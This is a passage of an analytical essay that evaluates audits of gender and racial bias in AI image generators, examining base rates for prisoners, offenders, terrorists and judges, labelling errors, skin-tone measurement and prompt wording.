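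"Inmate" can also mean someone in a local jail, where people await trial or serve short sentences. Jails held an average of 664,800 people in 2023, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Jail Inmates in 2024* (2026). That year 47% of them were white, 36% Black and 14% Hispanic, in bureau figures that Drug Policy Facts' *Race and Prisons* reproduces. Adding jails to prisons brings people of colour down to a little under two-thirds of all inmates. (The sum is rough, since some state prisoners are held in local jails and appear in both counts.)

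### A rate is not a share

Bloomberg also suggested that the five-to-one ratio in its images might reflect reality, because Black Americans are in state prisons at nearly five times the rate of white Americans. However, the image ratio and the imprisonment ratio measure different things.

An imprisonment rate is the number of prisoners in a group divided by the number of people in that group. Mueller and Kluckow give 929 sentenced prisoners per 100,000 Black residents and 190 per 100,000 white residents, a ratio of 4.9. To compare the *numbers* of prisoners, one has to multiply each rate by the size of the population. Dividing their prisoner counts by their rates implies about 42 million Black residents and 195 million white ones, so

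Black prisoners ÷ white prisoners = (929 ÷ 190) × (42 ÷ 195) ≈ 1.05

The direct count is 394,500 Black prisoners and 370,500 white ones, a ratio of 1.06. In state prisons alone, which Bloomberg was writing about, the numbers are 348,300 and 336,300. The Black imprisonment rate is five times the white rate, but the Black population is less than a quarter as large, so the numbers of prisoners are nearly equal. There would be five Black prisoners for every white one only if the two populations were about the same size.

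The rate, P(prisoner | Black), is the chance that a Black resident is in prison, and the share, P(Black | prisoner), is the chance that a prisoner is Black. A picture of "an inmate" shows a prisoner, so the share is the relevant number. The rate measures how heavily imprisonment falls on each group, and the disparity between groups is very large. But more than 99% of Black Americans are not serving a prison sentence, which matters when a generator links Black people with prison.

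### Why race statistics cannot settle a question about skin tone

The five-to-one ratio is not a ratio of Black to white people in the first place. Bloomberg sorted faces into darker and lighter skin, while prison statistics sort people by race and ethnicity. To get from one to the other, one would need to know what fraction of each group has darker skin. If s is a group's share of prisoners and d the fraction of that group in the darker classes, then

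share of prisoners with darker skin = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Prison tables give each racial group's share of prisoners (s), but not the share of each group that has dark skin (d). The largest difficulty is estimating d for Hispanic people, who are nearly a quarter of prisoners and range from very pale to very dark. Some Black people also have light skin by the scale's standards, and the federal race categories used in these tables count a Middle Eastern man as white even if viewers see him as brown.

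The table shows how much the answer changes under different assumptions. It is based on the figures for all US prisons and the assumption that no white prisoner falls in the darker classes, and it treats five-to-one as 83% of the images.

| Assumption | Prisoners with darker skin | Images minus prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Only Black prisoners have darker skin | 33% | +50 points |
| Black prisoners and half of other people of colour do | 51% | +32 points |
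| All people of colour do | 69% | +14 points |

In every row of the table, Stable Diffusion's images show a larger share of darker-skinned inmates than the prisons hold. For the images to match the prisons, all prisoners of colour and almost half of the white ones would need to have darker skin. Dim lighting in the generated cells might cause some pale faces to be classed as darker, but probably not that many. Bloomberg was therefore very likely right that the model overrepresented darker-skinned inmates. Its comparison implies an excess of about 40 percentage points, which is within the table's range, but the full range is a better estimate than any single figure.

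### Thieves and drug dealers

Prison counts cover the prompt "inmate", but they fit "a person stealing" and "drug dealer" less well, because most people who steal or deal drugs are not in prison for it. The nearest figures are for prisoners by offence, and the demographics vary so much between offences that no single face could represent crime in general. The percentages below come from Mueller and Kluckow's counts of state prisoners at the end of 2022.

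| Most serious offence | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larceny or theft | 53% | 24% | 10% |
| Burglary | 40% | 29% | 16% |
| Robbery | 17% | 51% | 22% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 40% | 20% | 27% |
| Murder | 24% | 41% | 20% |
| Drug possession | 48% | 21% | 17% |
| Drug trafficking and other drug offences | 38% | 28% | 17% |

The "person stealing" that Bianchi and colleagues generated had stereotypically Black features, but among people in state prison for theft, white people outnumber Black people by more than two to one. Black people outnumber white people among those imprisoned for robbery, which is stealing by force or threat. Anyone defending the image as realistic would have to explain why a prompt about stealing should mean robbery.

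For drug dealing, even conviction figures differ on which group is largest, though it is not Black people in either set. White people are the largest group in the state prison category that includes trafficking, while Hispanic people are the largest group in the federal courts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Race of Sentenced Individuals by Type of Crime* covers 16,210 people sentenced for drug trafficking in fiscal year 2025, of whom 42.3% were Hispanic, 30.9% Black and 23.6% white. The state figures count everyone in prison on a given day, which gives more weight to people with long sentences, and the federal figures count the people sentenced in a year.

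All of these numbers describe people whom the police caught and the courts convicted. Arrest records also include people who were never convicted, but they depend on where the police look and whom they stop. Surveys about drug selling can reach sellers who were never caught, but they rely on honest answers and usually miss people who are already in prison. If Black and white sellers face different chances of arrest, or of a prison sentence after arrest, these three sources will give different base rates for the same activity, and the source closest to measuring who sells drugs is not the best documented. Bloomberg attributes part of the racial gap in imprisonment to bias in policing and sentencing. To the extent that this is right, a generator that matched the prison figures exactly would show the racial makeup of people punished for dealing, which differs from that of all dealers.

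### Attacks and deaths

Bloomberg cited a 2017 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) as evidence that the "terrorist" images were unrealistic. It wrote that radical Islamist extremists had carried out 23 deadly attacks on US soil since September 11, 2001, and far-right extremists nearly three times as many. This is correct, but according to the same report, the radical Islamist extremists killed more people.

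According to the report, as quoted in The New Civil Rights Movement's *Right-Wing Groups Commit Nearly 3 Out of Every 4 Deadly Extremist Attacks*, far-right extremists carried out 62 attacks that killed 106 people, and Islamist extremists carried out 23 attacks that killed 119. Far-right extremists were responsible for 73% of these attacks and 47% of the deaths. Diana Maurer of GAO said on the agency's podcast that each side was responsible for about half the deaths.

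The ranking by deaths depends heavily on one attack and even more on the starting date. The 2016 shooting at a nightclub in Orlando caused 41% of the deaths in Islamist attacks, or about 49 people. Without it, the Islamist total falls to about 70 and the far right leads in both deaths and attacks. GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* covers fatal attacks from September 12, 2001 to the end of 2016. Starting one day earlier would add almost 3,000 deaths to the Islamist total but hardly change the comparison of attacks.

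A picture of a terrorist shows a person, so the matching statistic would be a count of attackers, which neither measure provides. Someone would also have to establish what the attackers looked like, because ideology does not determine appearance. The period and country are choices too, and a user in Nigeria or Sri Lanka would have reason to choose differently. But no reading of GAO's figures supports a set of images in which more than nine in ten terrorists look Middle Eastern. Even on the measure least favourable to Bloomberg's argument, Islamist extremists account for 53%.

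### Prompts that may have no proper face

One response is that nobody should be looking for the right mix. Bianchi and colleagues argue that some requests are harmful in themselves, such as "the face of a poor person". Poverty is not a facial feature, so any face the generator produces suggests a link that doesn't exist or shouldn't be assumed. The argument is stronger for "a thug" or "an illegal person", because those labels are also accusations. A better base rate wouldn't help, because nobody can count thugs without first deciding who deserves the label.

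The argument is much weaker for prisoners. A newspaper may need to illustrate an article about prison education, or a novelist may want a prisoner on a book cover. Being a prisoner is a legal status, and a picture can convey it through a uniform or a cell door without implying that criminals have a certain kind of face. A robe identifies a judge in the same way. A rule against depicting any status that doesn't show in the face would also exclude nearly every job in the audits.

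*Physiognomy Revisited* describes an October 2026 experiment in which a model edited photographs to make the person look "criminal" or "innocent". A classifier could tell the two sets apart about 97% of the time, largely because the model kept adding mugshot backgrounds, booking placards and text. The researchers had to forbid these additions before they could study the faces.

The model also refused many of the requests, at uneven rates. When the prompt specified a Black identity, it refused 79.3% of the "criminal" edits and 17.3% of the "innocent" ones, the widest difference for any group tested. If a system refuses "criminal" pictures of Black people more often than those of other people, the "criminal" pictures that remain will underrepresent Black people, whatever the model has learned. A developer might still regard the refusals as a sensible precaution against a racist stereotype.

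These prompts also pose a problem for supporters of more varied images. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* says that diversity should not mean showing more women in criminal scenes than the statistics support, and that women are 18% of sentenced people in Germany and 5.6% of those in jail. It then counts four "thug" pictures made from prompts rewritten by ChatGPT as a success, although one of the four thugs is a woman, and 25% is above both figures. (When Mistral's language model rewrote the prompt, all four thugs were white men.) Anyone who accepts the paper's rule but wants equal shares for judges also has to explain why base rates should apply to unflattering roles and equality to flattering ones. There may be a good reason, for instance that an unearned association with crime does more damage than one with the bench, but that is a claim about harm rather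 than accuracy.

Bloomberg's reporters raised the prospect of police using image generators to make composite pictures of suspects, a use for which no demographic mix is right. Nicole Napolitano of the Center for Policing Equity warned that a realistic picture can convince a witness that this is the person, even when it is completely fake, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane called for a ban. If a witness remembers a height and a jacket but no face, a generator would fill in the face from its training data. Even if its output matched the prison population perfectly, that would be no evidence about the person the witness saw.

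## How far the counts can be trusted

Bloomberg's finding that women made up 3% of the pictured judges depends on which 300 pictures the generator produced, how the reporters read each face, and the keyword they typed. An error in any of these could create a false skew or hide a real one. No such error is large enough to explain the result for judges, but some could overturn other findings.

### Chance

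The simple margin of error works badly for shares near 0% or 100%, because it puts the same distance above and below the estimate. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 women in 300 images, the interval runs from 1.6% to 5.6%. Even the top of that range is about a sixth of the real share of 34%, so chance does not explain the gap.

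Many audits use far fewer images. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, made 10 pictures for each combination of model, job and prompt style, and ran no significance tests. If five of ten pictures show women, the interval runs from 24% to 76%. One of their models, SDXL Turbo, produced no women among its ten CEOs. A generator that matched the 31% of US chief executives who are women would do that about one time in 40, which is some evidence of a skew. But the study had 25 such sets for its plain prompts alone, so one or two odd results could easily be due to chance. Its largest changes are too big to put down to chance, such as the shift from no women to all women among Grok-2's CEOs when the prompt asked for diversity. The fall from 90% to 71% women among DALL·E 3's athletes can't be distinguished from chance at this sample size.

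Gupta and Brown made 100 images per job with each version of Stable Diffusion, but only 20 per job with OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which they added as a side comparison. They report that 68.5% of GPT's 100 images showed men, compared with 84.5% for the open models on the same five jobs. But 68.5% of 100 images is not a whole number of images, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. They call the comparison exploratory, and it is best ignored.

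Their main sample may also be less informative than its size suggests, because they reused the same 20 random seeds for all five wordings of each job. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, show pairs of pictures made from one seed with two different wordings. Features such as the pose often stay the same, while gender changes in only some pairs. If images that share a seed have a correlation of 0.25 in gender, the variance doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2) and the margin of error for a job grows from about 10 points to 14. Gaps of 60 points, such as the one for social workers, would still be well outside that margin, but small differences between jobs would be even less meaningful.

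Confidence intervals don't account for changes to the image generators. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, generated their 1,344 images with DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion at two separate times. They also registered their analysis in advance, which keeps researchers from picking the most striking comparison afterwards.

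### Who or what does the labelling

People can label the pictures, as Bloomberg's reporters did, but they don't always agree. In the study by Raza and colleagues, at least two annotators labeled each image, and their kappa was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, a kappa of 0.82 means that two annotators agree on about 91% of the images.

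Software is cheaper for large audits. With CLIP, an auditor supplies two texts, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and the program picks the one whose embedding is closer to the image's. DeepFace and FairFace detect a face and pass it to a neural network trained on labelled photographs of real people. FairFace's developers balanced its training photographs by race, gender and age.

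The newest method is to give the picture to a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask a question about it. Contreras used such a model to classify whether each person was a man. It rarely disagreed with the human rater, and mostly on ambiguous pictures, such as those with a hidden face, where the human was more willing to guess. An older question-answering model did far worse in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), which studied pictures of two people. Its answers had almost no agreement with human labels, while FairFace's agreed well.

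### How labelling errors distort a share

A labelling program can mistake women for men and men for women, and the two errors rarely cancel out. Its *sensitivity* is the share of women it labels as women, and its *specificity* is the share of men it labels as men. The false-positive rate, 1 − specificity, is the share of men it labels as women. An auditor will therefore observe

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

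and can recover the truth by solving for it:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 90% of the images show women, and the program recognises 75% of the women and 98% of the men. The auditor will report 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 67.7%. The correction gives (0.677 − 0.02) / 0.73, which is 90% again. The same program does much less damage when most of the people are men:

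| True share of women | Share the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 34% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 38.5% |
| 90% | 67.7% |

A program that mislabels some women as men will barely affect a finding about engineers but can badly distort one about nurses. Labelling error cannot explain the result for judges either. To count 3% women in images that actually showed 34%, Bloomberg's reporters would have had to mistake about ten of every eleven women for men.

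Teo and colleagues tested the correction on generated faces. They paid workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, and treated those labels as the truth. By those labels, women made up 64.2% of the faces from the generator StyleGAN2. A program with about 97% accuracy estimated the share at 61%, and a weaker one, which recognised 80% of women and 92% of men, estimated it at 53.2%. The correction raised these estimates to 63.8% and 63.6%.

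The weaker program's 95% interval was narrow, from 52.6% to 53.8%, but 11 points too low. Generating more images narrows the interval but doesn't correct a program's consistent errors. Errors of this size matter most for claims of small improvements. One earlier method for making generators fairer had a reported relative gain of 2.35%, less than half the error of the 97% program.

### DeepFace and the traditionally female jobs

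The correction requires the program's error rates on the kind of pictures in the audit. Error-rate estimates for DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used, vary widely.

The most favourable result comes from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). It used prompts that named everyone's gender and race, such as "a group of three Black women", and tested the programs on the 1,832 resulting faces. CLIP got the gender right for 99.9%, FairFace for 99.7% and DeepFace for 92.7%.

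In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of DeepFace's errors were on images of women. In plain portraits from Stable Diffusion 2.1, it recognised 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women. In portraits from the newer 3.5 Medium, it recognised 100% of the men and 76.5% of the women. It did worst on Black women, recognising 32.5% in the 2.1 portraits and 58.5% in the 3.5 Medium portraits. When the prompt asked for an "unhappy" woman, it recognised about one in ten.

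This test was harder than a normal audit because Doh and colleagues cropped out clothing and background. They also counted a label as wrong whenever it differed from the gender in the prompt, so if the generator drew a man by mistake, a correct DeepFace label counted as an error. That can't have happened often, since FairFace's labels matched the prompt for 96.8% and 99.8% of the same women. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) also traced most of its mismatches between machine and human labels to DeepFace, though it described them as minor.

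DeepFace classified 76.4% of Gupta and Brown's images as showing men. They argue that if the true split were even, only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain that figure. DeepFace would have had to miss 53% of the women. But Doh and colleagues found that it missed 49% of the women in Stable Diffusion 2.1 portraits, so an error of about that size can't be dismissed as implausible.

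The hand check is the best evidence that DeepFace did not miss half the women throughout. One author checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. At that error rate the author should have found about 11 errors, so the check rules it out. The check does not rule out the lower error rate from the 3.5 Medium portraits, which predicts three or four errors, because finding only two would not be unusual. The table applies both error rates to the published counts, averaged over all four versions.

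| Assumed accuracy of DeepFace | Women in ten traditionally male jobs | Women in ten traditionally female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (the published counts) | 5% | 42% |
| As on 3.5 Medium portraits | 6% | 55% |
| As on 2.1 portraits | 9% | 83% |
| US workforce | 20% | 81% |

In traditionally male jobs, including judge, women fall well short of their share of the workforce in every row of the table. The surprising finding that images of traditionally female jobs show mostly men is much weaker, because an error rate that the hand check allows would turn that majority into a majority of women. Women probably still fall short of their real share in these jobs, and some of the gaps are too wide for DeepFace's errors to explain. For example, women were 17% of the teachers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. The worst accuracy in the table would raise that only to 33%, and women are 74% of teachers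 in the workforce.

The errors may also explain why DeepFace classified 40% of SDXL's nurses as men when Hammad and Sowah, sorting by eye, found no men. If all the nurses were women, DeepFace must have misclassified 40% of them. That rate is between the two that Doh and colleagues measured (24% and 49%).

The comparison between versions is the least reliable. DeepFace recognised women more often in the newer model's portraits, so an apparent rise in the share of women could come from faces that are easier to classify. Gupta and Brown's counts give 23% women for version 2.1 and 30% for 3 Medium. Correcting the first figure for DeepFace's accuracy on 2.1, and the second for its accuracy on 3.5 Medium, the closest model tested, changes the estimates to 44% and 39%, and the newer version looks worse. These corrections are too rough to prove that it is worse, but the hand check can't rule it out,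 because a random 50 images would include only about a dozen from each version. Relabelling all 8,000 images with FairFace would be an easy way to find out.

Race labels are even less reliable. In the test with groups of people, DeepFace got race right for 88% of faces and the other two programs for about 95%, after the researchers had excluded the Middle Eastern and Latino categories as too easily confused. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into a single group, "Others", because FairFace had done much worse on Latino and Indian faces in a set of real photographs. In a follow-up test, 19 human raters were right 89% to 97% of the time for white, Black and Asian faces, but often confused the three merged groups with one another. Gupta and Brown kept those groups separate, so their figures of 6.0% Latino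 and 8.9% Middle Eastern faces deserve little weight.

### Skin tone from pixels

An auditor can avoid race labels by measuring colour, as Bloomberg did when it matched each face's average skin colour to a Fitzpatrick type, a scale from dermatology. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, used a related method. They cropped each picture to the face and calculated the individual typology angle:

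ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is the lightness of the skin from 0 to 100, b* is its yellowness, and a larger angle means lighter skin. But L* also depends on the light in the scene. A face with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an angle of 45°, which the usual cut-offs class as light. If a dimmer room lowers the same face's L* to 55, the angle drops to 18°, which is two classes darker.

Lighting could distort comparisons between jobs. If a generator puts CEOs in bright offices and dishwashers in dim kitchens, averaging the pixels will make the dishwashers' skin look darker than it should. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed every image for gender, but the article mentions no similar check on skin type. Still, 70% of the generated fast-food workers fell in the darker types. If the true share were 30%, lighting would have to have pushed 40 of every 100 images across the line between types 3 and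 4. Lighting alone is unlikely to have done that, but it could easily have added ten percentage points.

The main alternative to Fitzpatrick is the Monk scale, ten tones designed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, who later partnered with Google. Fortune (2022) described it as significantly more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick scale and as inclusive as a 40-point one. The extra tones don't solve the lighting problem. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFELM*, a study from TikTok, point out that the ten tones are also unevenly spaced as colours, so a program that picks the nearest tone will assign far too many faces to tones 5 and 6, which cover most of the colour range.

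Jin and colleagues compared such a program with human labels on 2,337 synthetic faces. Its precision was only 0.36, even though they counted answers one tone too light or too dark as correct. Their own classifier reached 0.90. The comparison somewhat favoured their classifier, because they had trained it on 9,345 other faces from the same collection. It learned from faces generated for six broad geographic origins, and it uses the shape of the face as well as its colour. Using shape makes it less sensitive to lighting, but lets ancestry influence a measurement that was supposed to exclude it.

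Errors on a ten-tone scale matter less when an audit uses only two or three broad classes. On a collection with three classes, the pixel method's precision was 0.71. Nizam and Davis got consistent results with both scales, so the choice of scale probably matters less than the lighting and the matching method.

### The wording of the prompt

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the counts more than all these errors. Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that mean nearly the same thing, each beginning "A photo with the face of", and had people label the images.

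| Ending of the prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% |
| "one person" | 22.6% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% |

An auditor who used the prompt "a person" would have found a near-even split between men and women, while one who used "an individual" would have found a large male majority. Chance can't explain the difference with roughly 500 images per prompt, and neither can labelling software, since people labelled the images.

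Wording also affects the share of men in images of jobs. Of Gupta and Brown's five phrasings, "a headshot of a judge" specifies little besides a face, while "a professional photograph of a judge at work" also implies a setting and a task. Their sensitivity score, the average spread in the share of men across the phrasings, rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.0 in both 2.1 and SDXL, and to 13.3 in 3 Medium. The score doesn't show which wording produces more men.

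Part of each score is noise from the small samples, about 11 points for a job with an even split but only about 5 for one with 95% men. The counts for traditionally female jobs were closer to an even split, so this noise probably explains much of the reported finding that those jobs are more sensitive to wording. Across this mix of jobs, the noise should average roughly 8 points. Because variances add, the part due to wording is about √(9.6² − 8²) ≈ 5 points in the oldest version and √(13.3² − 8²) ≈ 11 in the newest. The reused seeds make these estimates rough, but the increase between versions is probably real.

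Wording could therefore change the size of the gap for judges, but is much less likely to remove it. Gupta and Brown averaged over five wordings, and women's share of the judges pictured was still below their share in the workforce in all four versions. For a job where the gap is only 5 or 10 points, an audit with a single wording can't establish even the direction of the gap.

### Labelling people by their looks

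Some critics object to the labels themselves, however accurate they are. Gender identity is not visible, and race is a social category that differs between countries and periods. On this view, an auditor who sorts faces into men and women, or into four races, treats appearance as proof of identity, which is the habit the audit is meant to expose. An audit that allows only "man" and "woman" will also count no non-binary people, whatever the generator draws.

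Contreras replies that the people in the pictures have no gender identity to get wrong, so the labels record visual cues that viewers interpret as male or female. Wei and colleagues say that they measure how a model encodes gender visually, and they call their racial categories a measurement device. If the concern is stereotyping, perceived gender is the right thing to count, because a stereotype in a picture can affect viewers only through what they see. The reply is less convincing as a defence of allowing only two labels, male and female. Contreras accepts that as a limitation, and an "unclear" category would partly fix it.

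If auditors treat the labels as a record of what viewers see, they must count a program's label as correct only when viewers agree with it. If DeepFace labels a face as a man's and viewers see a woman, the label is wrong. Checking labels against a prompt's wording is then only a substitute for checking them against viewers' judgments. The choice of viewers also matters. Raza and colleagues used annotators with backgrounds in computer science, media and journalism, who may perceive faces differently from the wider public.

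Comparisons with the workforce are also difficult because labour statistics come from a survey of households, while the image counts come from strangers looking at faces. The two methods rarely differ enough on gender to affect a gap of 31 points, but they differ much more on race, as the confusion over Latino faces suggests. Nizam and Davis regard race as impossible to infer reliably from appearance, so they measure only skin tone in the finished pictures. When their target comes from workforce figures by race, they therefore cannot say whether the pictures have met it.

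## The case for matching the real workforce, and the question of which judges to count

Supporters of proportional representation think a generator should show women as judges about as often as women serve as judges. Their best argument is that people learn from pictures. Most people have met few judges, so someone who asks for a photo of one and gets a realistic courtroom scene may assume it shows what judges typically look like. If 97 out of 100 such pictures show men, viewers could form a false belief about how many judges are women.

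The rule is also easy to check. Courts and governments publish the figures, so anyone can generate a few hundred pictures, count the women and compare. The rule also means developers don't have to decide what share of judges should be women, a decision they are badly placed to make. People who disagree bitterly about that can still agree on the actual share. This last advantage is limited, though, because someone has to choose which judges to count.

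### Yardstick or goal

Researchers often compare pictures with labour statistics but rarely argue that the two should match. Bloomberg called US labour data a "reasonable measuring stick" because training data comes from an internet dominated by American material. The US has more than half of the world's secure internet servers, and English is the most common language in Stable Diffusion's training captions. These facts make American-looking output likely, but they don't show that it is desirable, especially for users outside the US.

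Gupta and Brown calculate workforce gaps, but their abstract concludes that no model achieves gender parity, which is a different standard. Contreras uses labour figures to confirm that the test's "male" and "female" professions are correctly labelled and to measure exaggeration, but ranks the models by how close they come to 50%. Klassert and colleagues call German employment statistics a more accurate social reference point, but their bias score measures distance from an even split.

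Smith and colleagues list audits such as Naik and Nushi's under proportional representation only because those audits compare pictures with the workforce, so proportional representation may have fewer supporters than the survey suggests. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* comes closer to endorsing it, but only for pictures of criminals.

### Two meanings of "representative"

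Some of the appeal of matching the workforce comes from the word "representative". *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word's history. In statistics it often means a proportionate match. The statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population. In politics it can mean that officials resemble the people they stand for in ways that matter, such as sharing their experiences.

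These meanings lead to different answers for judges. Ms. Magazine's *Women Are Improving the Federal Bench* (2023) argues that the US needs judges who "reflect and represent all of us", and the American Constitution Society's *Diversity of the Federal Bench* holds that courts should look like the people they represent. A Council of Europe study defends gender diversity in the higher courts partly as a symbol of women's progress. By this political standard, a bench that is 34% women is unrepresentative, since women are half the population. Pictures with 34% women would be a representative sample of that bench but would not meet the political standard.

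So a person who asks for "representative" pictures of judges could want 34% women or 50%. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word usually needs further explanation, and they also warn about the authority it gives to claims. For example, in the 1930s and 1940s the pollster George Gallup presented his surveys both as scientific samples and as a voice for the common man, although they also served businesses, the media and political parties.

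Kiaer's miniature is a poor model for an image generator because most users see only a few pictures. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 use of "representative" fits better, because he applied the word to the method of drawing a sample instead of to the sample itself. In that sense, a generator that shows women 34% of the time is representative of a bench with 34% women, even if one user gets five men in a row.

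A true miniature would also have to match the population on every feature at once, which is impossible. If 34% of real judges are women and 20% are people of colour, a set of 46 white men, 34 white women and 20 men of colour matches both totals but includes no women of colour. Someone has to choose which features to match, such as gender, race and their combination, and which to ignore, such as height and beards.

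### Which country and which court

The National Association of Women Judges, one of Bloomberg's two sources for its 34% figure, counted 5,767 women among 17,936 US state judges in 2017, or 32%. The share is higher in England and Wales, where women made up 40% of court judges and 54% of tribunal judges in the official statistics for 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Judging statistics show mixed bag on diversity progress* (2026). Today's Conveyancer (2026) gives 45% for all judges combined.

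Most judges in Europe are women. The Council of Europe's *Efficiency and quality of justice in Europe* (2026), which uses 2025 data from 45 countries, puts their share at 60%. In Luxembourg it was 72% in 2022, according to Chronicle.lu. The OECD attributes part of the difference between countries to how they recruit judges. Civil law systems can hire women straight from law school, before any career break, whereas common law systems require at least five or seven years of experience after qualifying.

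At the other extreme, AfricanLII (2022), a legal information site, summarizes a report in which women are 6% of judges and magistrates in Nepal and less than 1% in Egypt. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had no women judges as of 2019. The low figures need some caution, because the report also puts Pakistan below 1% but says all of its family court judges are women. Both can be true only if family court judges are less than 1% of the country's judges.

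Even within one country, the baseline depends on which courts are counted, because women's share of judges tends to be lower in higher courts. In the EU countries that belong to the OECD, women were 63% of judges in courts of first instance in 2018, 54% in courts of second instance and 36% in supreme courts, the OECD reports. EIGE, the EU's gender equality institute, puts women at 45.5% of the EU's supreme court judges in 2025, up from 33.0% two decades earlier. In England and Wales, women hold 30% of posts in the High Court and above but 49% of deputy district judgeships, according to Legal Futures' *Little progress for Black lawyers and solicitors in race for bench*.

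In American states, the share of women can instead rise with the level of the court. Harshman (2025), in *FAQ*, a page of the National Center for State Courts, reports that women are 43% of judges on the states' highest courts, well above the 32% for all state judges in 2017. In Wisconsin, an extreme case, women hold six of the seven supreme court seats but are only about 37% of the state's judges, according to the Wisconsin Women's Council's *Women in the Judiciary*. A prompt for "a judge" doesn't specify the court, and viewers can hardly identify it from a robe and gavel.

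The table compares the share of women on these benches with the share in Stable Diffusion's images of judges, which Bloomberg found to be 3%, and with a hypothetical generator that shows 34%. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Judges | Women | Gap if pictures show 3% | Gap if pictures show 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, 2022 | 72% | −69 | −38 |
| Europe, 2025 | 60% | −57 | −26 |
| EU supreme courts, 2025 | 45.5% | −42.5 | −11.5 |
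| England and Wales, courts and tribunals, 2026 | 45% | −42 | −11 |
| Highest courts of US states, 2025 | 43% | −40 | −9 |
| England and Wales, courts only, 2026 | 40% | −37 | −6 |
| US judges, Bloomberg's figure | 34% | −31 | 0 |
| US state judges, 2017 | 32% | −29 | +2 |
| England and Wales, High Court and above, 2026 | 30% | −27 | +4 |
| Nepal | 6% | −3 | +28 |
| Kuwait, 2019 | 0% | +3 | +34 |

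Deciding whether a generator matches the workforce also requires setting how large a gap to allow. With the five-point window that Naik and Nushi used, the generator that showed 3% women fails against every group of American and European judges in the table but passes for Nepal and Kuwait. The generator that showed 34% women passes against US judges generally, misses the European figure by 26 points, and shows far too many women to match Nepal.

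The criticism of Stable Diffusion therefore doesn't depend on a precise target, at least for American and European users. Women make up between 30% and 72% of the judges on their countries' benches, far more than the 3% in the model's images of judges. Fixing the problem is harder than pointing it out, because a developer has to choose a specific percentage to aim for.

The choice of country matters less for averages over many jobs than it does for judges, where switching from the US to Europe nearly doubles the gap. Contreras asked four language models to find US and global labour figures and took the median for each profession. In the stereotypically male professions, the share of men is about three percentage points higher worldwide (84.5%) than in the US, so switching to the global baseline reduces the generators' excess of men from about 12 points to between 8 and 9.

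A company with users worldwide could use each person's own country as the baseline, or let users set the target themselves. Under the first option, an image generator would have shown Kuwaitis no women judges in 2019, and a consistent supporter of proportional representation would have to accept that.

### Which year

Women's share of the bench has risen quickly in many places, so a baseline goes out of date. The NAWJ's count of US state judges was 27% women in 2012 and five points higher in 2017. In California, the share was 45% at the end of 2025, up 17.8 points since December 2006, according to the Judicial Council of California's *2026 Judicial Demographics Report* (2026), which implies a share of about 27% in 2006. Wisconsin went from 15% in 2005 to nearly 37% in 2025. The European figure has also changed from the 57% in the previous Council of Europe report, which Agence Europe noted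 in *Council of Europe publishes its 2024 report on efficiency and quality* (2024).

The Federal Judicial Center's *Demography of Article III Judges, 1789-2024* records that every federal judge with life tenure was a man until 1928, and that the number of women then grew slowly until the late 1970s. Women's share of US judges must have passed through 3% on its way from zero to roughly a third, so Stable Diffusion's pictures would have been accurate for some earlier period. If its training images included many old photographs and portraits, that might explain part of the skew, but it wouldn't make the pictures accurate now.

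New appointments are another possible baseline, but an unstable one. Of the 140 federal judges the Senate confirmed from 2021 to August 2023, 94 were women, or 67%, according to Ms. Magazine. The Pew Research Center's *Black women account for a small fraction of the federal judges* puts the share of women at 28% among the first 67 judges Donald Trump appointed in his first term. A generator that matched federal appointments would have had to change its share of women by almost 40 points after a change of president. In England and Wales, Legal Futures reports that women received 55% of the recommendations for legal posts in the year to March 2026, 15 points more than their share of court judges.

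Someone who asks for a picture of a judge is asking for a person who has the job, so sitting judges are a more natural baseline than appointments, although appointments are a better guide to where the profession is heading. In the US federal courts, the baseline also depends on whether it includes judges who have taken senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which they may go on hearing cases. The Center for American Progress found that people of colour were 20% of all sitting federal judges in 2020 and 27% of active ones.

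### Small samples, merged jobs and prompts nobody counts

The household survey behind Gupta and Brown's 34% for judges is reliable for common jobs like nurse or teacher, but it includes very few judges. The US has roughly 160 million workers and, by the NAWJ's count, about 18,000 state judges, so a survey of 100,000 workers would include about 11 of them. If four of the 11 were women, the 95% confidence interval for women's share of judges would run from 15% to 65%.

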